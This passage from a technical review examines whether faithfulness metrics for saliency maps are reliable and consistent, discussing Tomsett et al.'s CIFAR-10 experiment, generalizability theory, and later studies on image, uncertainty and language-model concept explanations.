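The inter-method check gave higher values, at least for MoRF. Without the edge detector, the mean correlation between methods ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 for MoRF, depending on the settings, and from 0.13 to 0.18 for F. The 0.67 and the alpha of 0.37 come from the same scores, obtained with 100 removals and the dataset mean. With those settings, the same images tend to score high across methods, but the metric's ranking of the methods changes a good deal from one image to another.

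Including the edge detector lowered the mean correlation between methods, although it raised alpha for MoRF. Its maps don't depend on the network, so there is little reason to expect its scores to correlate with those of the other methods. Choosing between the dataset mean and random colours affected the mean correlation much less than it affected alpha.

The next table gives the internal consistency results, with all AOPC scores taken after 100 removals. The first three rows use the dataset mean, and the last compares the two replacements.

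| Scores compared | Sensitivity analysis | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| F and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with mean and MoRF with random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Low scores are good for LeRF, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing them. If they used the scores as they stood, the negative correlations between F and LeRF show very weak agreement rather than disagreement. The positive correlations between MoRF and LeRF are worrying because they mean the two metrics disagree. For SHAP, the images whose maps look most faithful in MoRF order strongly tend to look least faithful in LeRF order.

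A likely reason is that the network's confidence is more fragile on some images than on others. If removing almost any pixels from an image makes the output fall sharply, the AOPC will be high in both orders, whatever the quality of the map. The team's results by class fit this account. Maps of frog images generally had better MoRF scores than maps of other classes but worse LeRF scores, so the output fell further in both cases. They also had better F scores, which fragility alone doesn't obviously explain. The team think the classes differ because of how the network has learned to represent each one and how well the maps capture this, but they left the analysis for later work.

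If fragility explains much of the variation in AOPC, it would also help explain the high inter-method correlations for MoRF. All the methods would score high on a fragile image, even if their maps had little in common.

Agreement is strongest overall in the last row of the table, as expected, because the two versions of the metric remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement colour. Even so, the correlation is only 0.57 for the edge detector and 0.58 for deep Taylor decomposition, so changing the colour reordered many of the images.

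### Why the two removal orders disagree

The team offer two explanations for the reversal between MoRF and LeRF, one of which concerns edges. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of a single colour, such as a clear sky behind an aeroplane. LeRF removes these areas first, and replacing them with the dataset mean removes little information that helps the network recognise the class. Maps that concentrate on edges therefore get good LeRF scores, whether or not the network relies on those edges.

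In MoRF order, the same maps score poorly because an edge remains visible after its pixels are replaced. Replacing every pixel along the outline of a white horse with a uniform grey changes the outline's contrast but does not remove it. The network can still use part of the information in the highest-scoring pixels, so its output falls less than it should and the map looks unfaithful. Random colours break up an outline more effectively, and both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition improved in MoRF order when random colours were used. Gevaert and colleagues mention a related drawback of using the dataset mean, which hardly changes a pixel that is already close to it.

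The other explanation concerns the negative scores that gradient times input and SHAP assign. With these methods, LeRF order starts with the most negative pixels, not the ones closest to zero. These pixels are supposed to be evidence against the class, so removing them should raise the output and give an excellent LeRF score. But on 59% of the test images, the network already gave its chosen class a probability of at least 0.99. On those images, the output could rise by at most 0.01 but could fall much further if altering the pixels disturbed the network in some other way.

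The team tested this on only the 1,600 images for which the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower. On these, the methods with negative scores did better than random removal in LeRF order. This is good evidence that very confident predictions contribute to the poor scores, although low-confidence images may differ from the rest in other ways. It also suggests that the reversal came partly from this network's confidence and might be weaker on a less confident network.

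A later experiment on the same dataset found that the replacement value matters even more than these explanations suggest. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, compared eight gradient-based saliency methods. They ranked the methods by how far a classifier's accuracy fell over the whole dataset as they removed pixels, once in MoRF order and once in LeRF order, and correlated the two rankings. When they replaced the pixels with a fixed value, the correlation was 0.01. When they instead estimated each missing pixel from a weighted average of its neighbours, with a little noise added, the correlation rose to 0.58.

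Rong and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the shape of the holes left by removing pixels. If a saliency method marks the pixels of a horse, replacing them all with grey leaves a horse-shaped hole, and a network can recognise the class from its shape. To measure how much class information these shapes contain, they trained a network on masks that show only where pixels were removed. For one of the saliency methods, it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images. Estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours makes the holes much harder to detect.

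This explanation works best for networks trained on images with holes, because they can learn what the shapes mean. But while the correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.61 for retrained networks, it improved almost as much for a network without such training. The network in the 2019 experiment had no such training either. Leaked shapes are therefore probably not the only cause, and it may matter as much that the filled-in images are closer to real photographs. The better replacement also didn't remove the conflict entirely. Rong's team suggest that complete agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be particularly good at finding the irrelevant pixels, which is what LeRF tests.

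### How far the results reach

Tomsett and colleagues describe their results as an illustration that faithfulness metrics can be unreliable and inconsistent. They don't claim that the metrics are always unreliable, and they advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. They also don't claim to know the cause in this case. The scores depend on the network, the saliency method and the metric together, and they say it is very hard to separate the contributions.

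Later accounts sometimes leave these limits out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of saliency methods, cites the experiment as showing that the method one metric ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. The experiment has examples of this. Gradient times input came first in MoRF order with the dataset mean and last in LeRF order, and the edge detector came last on F but did very well in LeRF order. But results for five sets of maps on one small network can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

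Similar checks have since given much better results for some metrics. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applied them to explanations of a model's uncertainty rather than its predictions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the consistency of the rankings from image to image was 0.847 for one metric and close to zero for another.

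## What a low or high coefficient implies

A faithfulness metric can give two maps different scores because some images score higher regardless of method, some methods score higher regardless of image, a method does unusually well on a particular image, or the scores contain random error. What a coefficient implies depends on how much each of these contributes. The formulas below are mostly standard, but the worked examples are original calculations from invented scores and published coefficients.

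### The parts of a score

Write $S_{im}$ for a metric's score for the map that method $m$ produces for image $i$. It can be split as

$$S_{im} = \mu + a_i + b_m + c_{im} + e_{im}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores, $a_i$ is the image effect, $b_m$ is the method effect, $c_{im}$ is the interaction between the two and $e_{im}$ is error. *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* splits a person's answers to a questionnaire in the same way, with people, questions and countries as the effects.

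In the invented block of AOPC scores, method B's map of image 3 scores 0.80. The overall mean is 0.433, image 3 averages 0.25 above it, and method B averages 0.017 above it, so the expected score is 0.70. The remaining 0.10 is either interaction or error. Method B may suit image 3 particularly well, or the score may be high by chance. A single score per map isn't enough to tell which.

A standard analysis of variance on the twelve scores gives estimated variances of 0.0372 for the image effect, 0.0085 for the method effect and 0.0067 for interaction and error together. As the earlier changes to this block showed, alpha ignores the image effect and inter-method rho ignores the method effect. If the parts are independent of one another, then roughly

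$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{method}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}, \qquad \rho \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{image}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

where "rest" means interaction plus error. For the invented block, these ratios are 0.56 and 0.85. The actual coefficients are 0.465 and 0.87, so the approximation is rough, as one would expect with ranks and only four images.

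A metric can get a perfect reliability coefficient without measuring faithfulness. Suppose a metric ignores the saliency map and returns the fall in the model's output when the whole image is blurred. Every method gets the same score on a given image, so the inter-method rho is 1, but the metric can't be used to compare methods. A metric that scores maps by the alphabetical position of the method's name ranks the methods identically on every image, so its alpha is 1.

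Like the alphabetical metric, a real metric could reward a fixed property of a method, such as rarely giving negative scores, whether or not the scores are right. Fresz and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.98 on a task that they expected the network to fail.

### When the best method varies from image to image

Suppose method A is more faithful than method B on 50 images and less faithful on another 50. A metric that ranked the two methods correctly on every image would have an alpha of −0.005, the lowest value possible with two methods and 100 images.

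Tomsett and colleagues justify their checks with the principle that a valid metric must be reliable. If reliability means agreement between images, this example contradicts that principle. The principle works in psychology because several raters assess the same patient, who has one true score, so any disagreement between the raters is error. Two images are different inputs, and the same method need not give the more faithful map for both. Alpha counts the interaction $c_{im}$ as error, although it may be part of each map's true faithfulness.

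Real interactions between method and image are easy to imagine. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the team standardised the inputs so that the dataset mean became zero. Gradient times input therefore gives any pixel close to the mean a score near zero, however sensitive the network is to it, while sensitivity analysis may give the same pixel a high score. If a metric replaces pixels with random colours, the better of the two methods could depend on whether the important parts of an image have average colours.

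How often this happens is harder to establish. Fresz and colleagues found low correlations between methods and inferred an interaction between method and image, in which some images are harder for particular methods and not just harder for all of them. But a noisy metric would also produce low correlations.

Psychologists have found a related puzzle in the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word spells a different colour, and even small samples show this. But when researchers test the same people twice, the size of each person's slowdown is often poorly reproducible. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this puzzle in *The reliability paradox*. Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that real differences between people raise test-retest reliability but make the average effect harder to detect. A task with a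 very consistent average effect can therefore be poor at telling people apart.

The same conflict can arise with saliency methods. Suppose method A scores 1 unit higher than method B on average, and the metric's error adds 1 to the variance of the difference between them. The table assumes normal distributions and compares two sets of images, one where A's true advantage varies little from image to image and one where it varies a lot.

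| Variance of A's real advantage | Images on which A scores higher | Alpha | Test-retest reliability of A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The metric is equally noisy in both rows. Most of the variation in A's advantage is noise in the first row, while most of it in the second is real and would show up again on a second run, even though alpha is much lower there than in the first.

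### One image or thousands

Comparing images to raters makes low alphas look worse than they are for many purposes. It is more natural to compare the saliency methods to students and the images to exam questions. Alpha then measures how well one question separates the students, and inter-method rho measures whether the students find the same questions hard. Exams have many questions because one is not expected to settle which student is better.

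Averaging over $n$ images leaves the method effect unchanged but divides the variance of everything else by $n$. If $r$ is the reliability of the ranking from one image, the reliability of the average over $n$ images is

$$R_n = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{method}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/n} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how lengthening a test affects its reliability. Alpha can replace $r$ because, with many images, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between two images. $R_n$ is then roughly the expected correlation between the methods' average ranks on two separate sets of $n$ images.

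The next table applies the formula to three alphas from the CIFAR-10 experiment, all without the edge detector.

| Metric | 1 image | 16 images | 61 images | 216 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, dataset mean | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 removals, random colours | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 removals, dataset mean | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

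For the average ranking to reach a reliability of 0.9, it must cover about 216 images if alpha is 0.04, 61 if it is 0.13, and 16 if it is 0.37. All three numbers are small compared with a test set of 10,000 images. With only two methods, an alpha of 0.04 would mean that the better-scoring method comes first on about 60% of images. A single image would be a poor guide to which method scores better, but over 216 images the better method would come first on a majority more than 99% of the time.

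Low alphas therefore undermine verdicts on single images far more than averages over a dataset. Tomsett's team warn that comparative rankings of saliency methods can be untrustworthy. For rankings based on dataset averages, the alphas are weak evidence of this. Better evidence is that the rankings changed when the team changed the replacement colour or the order of removal. The formula strengthens that evidence, because with 10,000 images the reversal between MoRF and LeRF can hardly be due to which images happened to be in the test set.

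All of this assumes that the images are drawn independently from the population the user cares about. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, scores depended on the class, so a reproducible ranking from 216 photographs of frogs might not hold for trucks. Near-identical frames from one video would provide much less information than the same number of independent images. Averaging also does not remove a constant bias, so a metric biased toward the wrong method will rank it first more reliably as images are added.

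Noise also makes differences between group averages harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) criticises the idea, which it traces to several earlier studies, that poor test-retest reliability matters only when researchers compare individuals. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, so a difference between the groups is smaller relative to that spread. Someone comparing a metric's scores for frogs and trucks would need more images to detect the same difference.

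### Which methods are in the comparison

Alpha also depends on how different the saliency methods are from one another, because it is a measure of relative reliability. Krajcsi distinguishes absolute reliability, the size of the measurement error, from relative reliability, which compares the error with the real differences between the people measured. The same test can have a lower reliability coefficient among university students than among everyone their age, because the students are more alike.

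A bad baseline such as the edge detector has the opposite effect, because it adds a large method effect. The earlier calculation for four real methods extends to any number. If the average rank correlation for $M$ methods is $r$, adding one that always comes last changes it to

$$r' = 1 - \frac{M-1}{M+2}(1-r)$$

Adding a baseline that always ranks last can raise Spearman's rho even if the metric ranks the other methods no more consistently, because the differences between ranks stay the same while the largest possible differences grow. The effect is greatest when there are few methods. If a metric ranks two methods at random, adding the baseline raises the average correlation from 0 to 0.75. With twelve methods, the average rises only to 0.21.

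Even a precise metric may yield an alpha near zero when used to compare four slight variants of one saliency method, because the variants differ so little. Alpha therefore depends on the methods and images tested as well as on the metric. If one study reports an alpha of 0.3 and another 0.7, the second may have used a better metric or just a more varied set of methods.

### Noise and agreement between metrics

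Error has another effect on the internal consistency check, where it lowers the correlation between metrics. If two metrics have test-retest reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$ and their errors are independent, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Low reliability reduces the correlation between two metrics, an effect psychologists call attenuation. For example, two metrics that measure the same property, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, will correlate at only 0.63. These reliabilities describe how repeatable the scores for one method's maps are across images. Alpha would be the wrong number to use here because it concerns differences between methods.

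In the CIFAR-10 experiment, sampling pixels gave each F score a standard error of about 0.1. If the true F values for a method's maps also had a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, the reliability of F would be 0.5. Its correlation with any other metric could then not exceed 0.71. The observed correlation of 0.34 between F and MoRF for sensitivity analysis would correspond to a true correlation of at least 0.48.

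This correction is substantial, but it can't account for every disagreement between metrics. The correlation between F and MoRF for SHAP was 0.00, so it stays at zero after the division. Attenuation also can't explain the conflict between MoRF and LeRF, because it moves correlations towards zero and never reverses their sign.

A shared source of error raises the correlation between two metrics, so a high correlation can come from something other than faithfulness. For example, the fragility of the network's output on an image affects the scores from both colour versions of MoRF.

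### What a retest would show

Tomsett's team ran no retest, but one would have been informative. New random colours, or a new choice of pixel positions for F, would have given the same maps different scores. (The random removal orders behind the AOPC baseline matter less, because each image has one baseline for all methods, so subtracting it doesn't affect the rankings.)

A retest with fresh colours and pixels would separate error from interaction, which a single run can't do. Averaging several runs per map would raise alpha if most of the variation were error, but alpha would stay low if most of it were interaction. A stable interaction could be a real difference in faithfulness or a quirk of the metric that repeats on every run.

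With random colours, the alpha for MoRF after 100 removals fell from 0.37 to 0.13, and the team suggested that the extra randomness might be responsible. The published coefficients allow a rough test of this explanation. If noise were the only cause, the combined variance of interaction and error would have had to grow almost fourfold, which would also have cut the inter-method correlation from 0.67 to about 0.34. The lowest inter-method correlation the team found for MoRF without the edge detector was 0.47, which suggests that noise was not the only cause.

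Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. Random colours probably also narrowed the differences between methods. Deep Taylor decomposition, one of the weaker methods with the dataset mean, got better MoRF scores with random colours, which would fit with this. The calculation treats rank coefficients as ratios of variances. It also assumes that the noise was independent for each method and left the image effect unchanged, so a real retest would be much better evidence.

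### Reliability or validity

In psychology's usual terminology, the correlation between AOPC and F is evidence about validity, not reliability. Internal consistency usually means agreement between parts of one test, such as its odd and even questions. Psychologists call agreement between different instruments for the same property convergent validity, a term associated with a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.

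In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) study explanations that identify patterns inside a language model rather than scoring its inputs. They use "reliability" as psychologists do, to mean agreement between repeated runs, subsets of the data or human raters. They drop measures whose reliability across repeated runs or subsets is below 0.9, then correlate the rest in a table like Campbell and Fiske's, which includes measures of more than one property.

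Measures of faithfulness should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of a different property. Li and colleagues found correlations averaging about 0.5 among faithfulness measures and from 0 to 0.3 between faithfulness and readability, which is how easily people can understand an explanation. Tomsett's team did not measure a different property for comparison, so it is harder to tell whether their correlation of 0.34 between F and MoRF reflects something that faithfulness metrics in particular share. Li's team also found more agreement between measures that altered the model in the same way, much as the two colour versions of MoRF agreed best in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

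The name given to a low correlation between metrics matters because it suggests a remedy. Low reliability suggests noise, which more data can reduce. If the problem is instead called low convergent validity, that suggests the metrics measure different things, and more data can't change that. Tomsett et al. concluded from their correlations that the metrics measure different things, although they called the check a form of reliability.

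Generalizability theory avoids some of this trouble by estimating several sources of variation at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963, and *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for measurements such as brain waves and heart rate. A researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores should distinguish. In a saliency study this would usually be the methods. Facets are the other conditions that vary, such as images, metrics, replacement colours, repeated runs and networks.

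The analysis first estimates how much variance comes from each facet and each interaction, as in the split of the invented block. It then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of a planned study, for instance one with more images or more runs per map. The Spearman-Brown formula is the simplest case of this prediction, with images as the only facet.

The researcher also has to decide which facets are fixed and which are random. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its raters as random, meaning as a sample from an endless supply of interchangeable raters. Someone who cares only about MoRF with the dataset mean can treat the metric as fixed. Someone who wants a conclusion about faithfulness in general has to treat metrics as a sample of the possible ones, and then disagreement between metrics about the methods counts as error. With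 $K$ metrics and a very large number of images, the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{method}} + \sigma^2_{\text{method} \times \text{metric}}/K}$$

The number of images no longer appears in the formula. Adding images can't resolve a conflict like the one between MoRF and LeRF.

Rocha and colleagues also distinguish relative error, which affects the order of the objects measured, from absolute error, which affects their scores. When every method is scored on the same images, the image effect doesn't change the order of the methods. In the invented block, the reliability for one image is then 0.56. But if each method were scored on a different image, the image effect would also count as error, and the reliability would fall to 0.16. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between AOPC scores from papers that used different images.

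A facet with only one condition is hidden, because its effect can't be estimated. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a single network, so the network was a hidden facet. Rocha's team warn that leaving out relevant facets tends to make reliability look too high, so even the low alphas from that experiment may overstate how consistently the metrics would rank methods across networks.

### When a user needs a verdict on one map

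The best defence of Tomsett's reading is that people often need to know whether a particular map is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the faithfulness of a saliency method from the faithfulness of an individual explanation, and point out that anyone who acts on individual model outputs usually cares about the individual explanation. A doctor looking at the map for one patient's scan gains little from knowing that the method did best on average over 10,000 other scans.

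For a user choosing a saliency map for a new image, a low alpha is a problem whether it comes from noise or from real variation. With two methods, the overall winner would come first on about 80% of images if alpha were 0.37, and on about 60% if it were 0.04. The ranking over the dataset is then a weak guide to which map will score best on the next image, as Tomsett et al. concluded.

The doctor could also run the metric on the competing maps for the scan being read, but alpha doesn't show whether that would work. If the variation between images is real, choosing the best-scoring map for each scan would be better than always using the overall winner. If the variation is mostly noise, that choice would be close to arbitrary, and the overall winner would be safer. A retest can help distinguish the two cases, but a repeatable score is useful only if the metric measures faithfulness.

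## Measurements on other datasets and other kinds of explanation

The CIFAR-10 experiment covered one small network, so its results might not apply to others. Four later studies took similar measurements on other models, without changing any model to improve the coefficients. Gevaert and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They also used image classifiers, but compared many more metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared metrics on models that read scanned forms, receipts and reports. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Emily Schiller and colleagues examined maps that explain a model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues examined patterns inside language models.

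### Eight image datasets

Gevaert's team used datasets of three image sizes, with a different network design for each size.

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST, FashionMNIST | Small convolutional network |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet-18 |

They took 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and applied 14 saliency methods. Six use the gradient: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, expected gradients, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP pass scores backwards through the network using modified rules. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and enlarges it, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.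 LIME and KernelSHAP switch off groups of pixels and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs.

The team scored the maps with 13 metrics, counting the variants separately.

| Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Deletion (MoRF and LeRF) | Average output while up to 15% of the pixels disappear |
| Insertion (MoRF and LeRF) | Average output while pixels appear on a blank canvas |
| Minimal Subset (deletion and insertion) | Fewest pixels whose removal changes the predicted class, or whose insertion restores it |
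| IROF (MoRF and LeRF) | Deletion with about 100 image segments in place of pixels |
| Sensitivity-n | Correlation between the summed scores of random pixel groups and the drops in output when they disappear |
| Seg-Sensitivity-n | The same with groups of segments |
| Infidelity | Squared error when the map predicts the effect of a perturbation |
| Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the map after a tiny change to the image |
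| Impact Coverage | Overlap between the top pixels and an adversarial patch, a pasted-in pattern that changes the prediction |

Max-Sensitivity measures how stable a map is, so there is no particular reason for it to agree with the faithfulness metrics.

Gevaert and colleagues chart Krippendorff's alpha for every metric and dataset, and describe most of the values as relatively low. Most metrics have their highest alphas on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but there is no clear pattern of difference between the 32-pixel and 224-pixel datasets, so alpha doesn't consistently fall as images get larger. MNIST and FashionMNIST also used a different network from the other datasets, so their higher alphas could equally come from the network or the image size. Both Insertion metrics have low alphas on all or almost all the datasets, and no metric has the highest alpha on every dataset.

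Impact Coverage has the highest alphas, although the team could compute it only on the three datasets with large images. The metric compares a map's top pixels with a solid patch. A coarse map in roughly the right place will fill most of the patch, while a speckled map in the right place will leave gaps. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which both produce coarse maps that mark whole regions, do much better on the metric than the other methods. Impact Coverage may therefore rank the methods consistently in part because coarse maps score higher on it, and coarseness is a fixed property of a method.

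The team also compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a closely related method that averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost all metrics. Alpha doesn't measure whether a ranking of methods carries over from one dataset to another, because it compares images within one dataset.

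### Maps that explain uncertainty

Schiller and colleagues studied which input features make a model uncertain. They ran a network many times on the same input, each time switching off a random set of neurons (Monte Carlo dropout) or connections (Monte Carlo dropconnect), and measured uncertainty as the variance of the predictions. They then applied a saliency method to each run and used the variance of each feature's scores across runs as its score in the uncertainty map.

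They used two datasets, Wine Quality and MNIST. Wine Quality has 11 measurements for each wine, from which a network predicts a quality rating. They split each dataset into five folds and scored 100 random test samples from each fold. For Wine Quality, they paired each of five saliency methods with either dropout or dropconnect, which gave ten ways of producing a map. For MNIST, they used four saliency methods, which gave eight ways.

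Their metrics cover several properties besides faithfulness:

- Feature flipping replaces the top-scoring features one by one and tracks the model's uncertainty, which should fall. It is the closest relative of AOPC here.
- Repeatability compares maps of the same input made with different random seeds.
- Relative input stability (RIS) measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.
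- Complexity is high if the map spreads its scores over many features.
- Relative rank improvement (RRI) disturbs a feature and checks whether it moves up in the map.
- Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) compares the map with one calculated from a linear approximation of the network's random switching.

Repeatability and UCS each come in two versions, which measure similarity by cosine or by Spearman's rho.

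The team's "ranking consistency" is the average Spearman correlation between the method rankings on two samples. Without ties, it nearly equals Krippendorff's alpha, so we can compare it directly with the CIFAR-10 values. The team also reports the inter-method correlation and a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a method's scores divided by their mean, averaged over the methods.

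| Metric | Inter-method, Wine | Inter-method, MNIST | Ranking consistency, Wine | Ranking consistency, MNIST | Variation, Wine | Variation, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.279 | 0.656 | 0.766 | 0.553 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.646 | 0.328 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Repeatability (Spearman) | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 | 1.227 | 0.000 |
| Feature flipping | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.845 | 0.261 | 0.166 | 1.200 |
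| RIS | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.136 | 0.280 | 8.858 | 21.577 |
| RRI | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.025 | 1.404 | 8.064 |
| UCS (cosine) | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.146 | 0.054 |
| UCS (Spearman) | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.862 | 0.847 | 2.646 | 0.000 |

Seven of the 16 values for ranking consistency pass the 0.65 cut-off, which no metric reached on CIFAR-10. Five of the seven are for Wine Quality, where the choice of methods probably helped raise the values. Schiller's team included SHAP and LIME, whose random sampling breaks an assumption behind the uncertainty maps, to test whether they would score lower. On the Spearman version of repeatability, the four combinations with SHAP or LIME averaged between 0.005 and 0.128, while the other six averaged at least 0.961.

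A clear split like this produces a high coefficient by itself. If a metric always ranked the same six methods above the other four but ordered the methods within each group at random, the average rank correlation would be 0.73. This is because the ranks 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, of which 6 comes from the difference between the groups. The observed value was 0.762, so if the split held on every sample, the average correlation within the groups was only about 0.13.

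Feature flipping on Wine Quality may be a similar case. The five dropconnect combinations averaged 0.891 to 0.947, while the five dropout combinations averaged 1.115 to 1.219. Lower scores are better. If every sample separated these two groups, that alone would give a correlation of 0.76. To reach the observed 0.845, the methods within each group would need an average correlation of about 0.36, or more if some samples did not separate the groups.

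On MNIST, dropconnect again had much better average scores for feature flipping, 0.490 to 0.512 against 0.745 to 0.749. But the ranking consistency was only 0.261, so the order of the methods varied greatly from image to image.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences between scores. All eight combinations on MNIST have a Spearman repeatability of 1.000 to three decimal places, but the ranking consistency is 0.527. A user would gain nothing from this ranking, even if it were consistent. The coefficient of variation, in contrast, can exaggerate small differences because it becomes very large when a mean is close to zero. For UCS (Spearman) on Wine Quality, SHAP has means of 0.041 and 0.003, which may be why the coefficient is as high as 2.646. For RIS, the team traced the high variation on Wine Quality to a few extreme outliers.

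### Does low inter-method agreement call for more metrics?

Twelve of the 16 inter-method correlations are below about 0.5, and Schiller and colleagues take this as a sign that no single metric is enough to evaluate uncertainty maps. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from these correlations, because they compare different methods' scores on the same metric and contain no information about whether a second metric would add anything.

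If every sample were equally easy to explain, even a perfect faithfulness metric would have an inter-method correlation of about zero. Two metrics could also both have high inter-method correlations but rank the methods in opposite orders. The team accept elsewhere in the paper that a low correlation needn't mean a metric has failed, because methods that work differently may succeed on different samples.

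The study has better evidence for its conclusion in the Wine Quality results. SHAP has the best RIS scores there, 4.5 and 4.9, while the gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation score between 24.1 and 45.9. Anyone who used only RIS would choose SHAP, even though it is among the worst on most of the other metrics. A simpler argument, which needs no statistics, is that the metrics test different properties, and a map can be perfectly repeatable while marking the wrong features.

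The inter-method correlations help show what each metric is good for. On Wine Quality, the cosine version of UCS has a ranking consistency of 0.787 and an inter-method correlation of 0.021, so it may be useful for comparing methods but is nearly useless for finding samples that are hard for all of them.

### Repeated runs, subsets of data and human raters

To measure random error, Gevaert's team scored the same images repeatedly with both Sensitivity-n and Seg-Sensitivity-n. Each run of Sensitivity-n tests 100 random groups of pixels. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so these are a tiny sample of the possible groups. Seg-Sensitivity-n also tests 100 groups, but they are groups of segments, and an image has far fewer segments than pixels.

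Relative to the total variance, repeated runs varied much more for Sensitivity-n than for Seg-Sensitivity-n, and the difference was largest on the three datasets with large images. Seg-Sensitivity-n also had the higher alpha on those datasets. This suggests that random error lowered alpha and that better sampling recovered some of the consistency. The change to segments may also have contributed in another way, because removing regions tests a different property of the map than removing scattered pixels does.

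Li and colleagues studied concepts, which are patterns in a language model's internal activity, such as one that responds to words for compass directions. They sampled 100 concepts from single neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activity into separate patterns. Most of the results come from the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

To measure a concept's faithfulness, the team either removed it from the model's activity or increased it very slightly. They then measured the change in the output by the training loss, the divergence between the old and new output distributions, the score of the predicted word, or the score of the correct word. They left out one of the eight combinations of intervention and measure because it was too slow, which left seven faithfulness metrics. They also tested readability metrics. Some of these check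 whether the words that most activate a concept are related. For another, LLM-Score, GPT-4 describes a concept and then predicts from the description where it will be active.

To measure test-retest reliability, the team computed each metric twice for every concept and took the Pearson correlation between the two sets of results. Only LLM-Score, which involves random sampling of words, had noticeably low reliability. The other metrics are deterministic, so their near-perfect correlations show only that repeating the calculation gives the same result.

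A harder test was whether a metric gave consistent results on different text. For this the team used Cronbach's alpha, a standard coefficient in psychology that is unrelated to Krippendorff's. If $X_j$ is a concept's score on subset $j$ of the data and $X$ is the sum of its scores over all $J$ subsets, then

$$\alpha_C = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

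where the variances are across concepts. If the subsets have nothing in common, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, and the coefficient is 0. If the same concepts score high on every subset, the sum varies much more, and the coefficient approaches 1. With equal variances, the formula reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula, with subsets in place of images. Cronbach's alpha therefore estimates the reliability of the total over all the subsets, whereas Krippendorff's alpha in the CIFAR-10 experiment concerned the ranking from a single image.

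Li's team used a textbook minimum of 0.9 as their cut-off. They ran the metrics on ten batches of 256 text passages each. If they calculated reliability across these batches, a metric could pass with an average correlation of only 0.47 between batches. Tomsett's team judged even their highest Krippendorff's alpha, 0.48, unreliable, but the average over ten such images would have a reliability of 0.90, just enough to pass Li's team's test. The two studies' verdicts therefore differ less than their cut-offs suggest.

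Three metrics failed the subset test. One was the faithfulness metric that increases a concept slightly and measures the change in loss, and the other two measure readability by how often words occur together. The remaining six faithfulness metrics passed. Mixing two kinds of concept may have helped, since larger differences between concepts raise the coefficient, and concepts from the sparse autoencoder scored better on average than the other kind on every metric the team compared.

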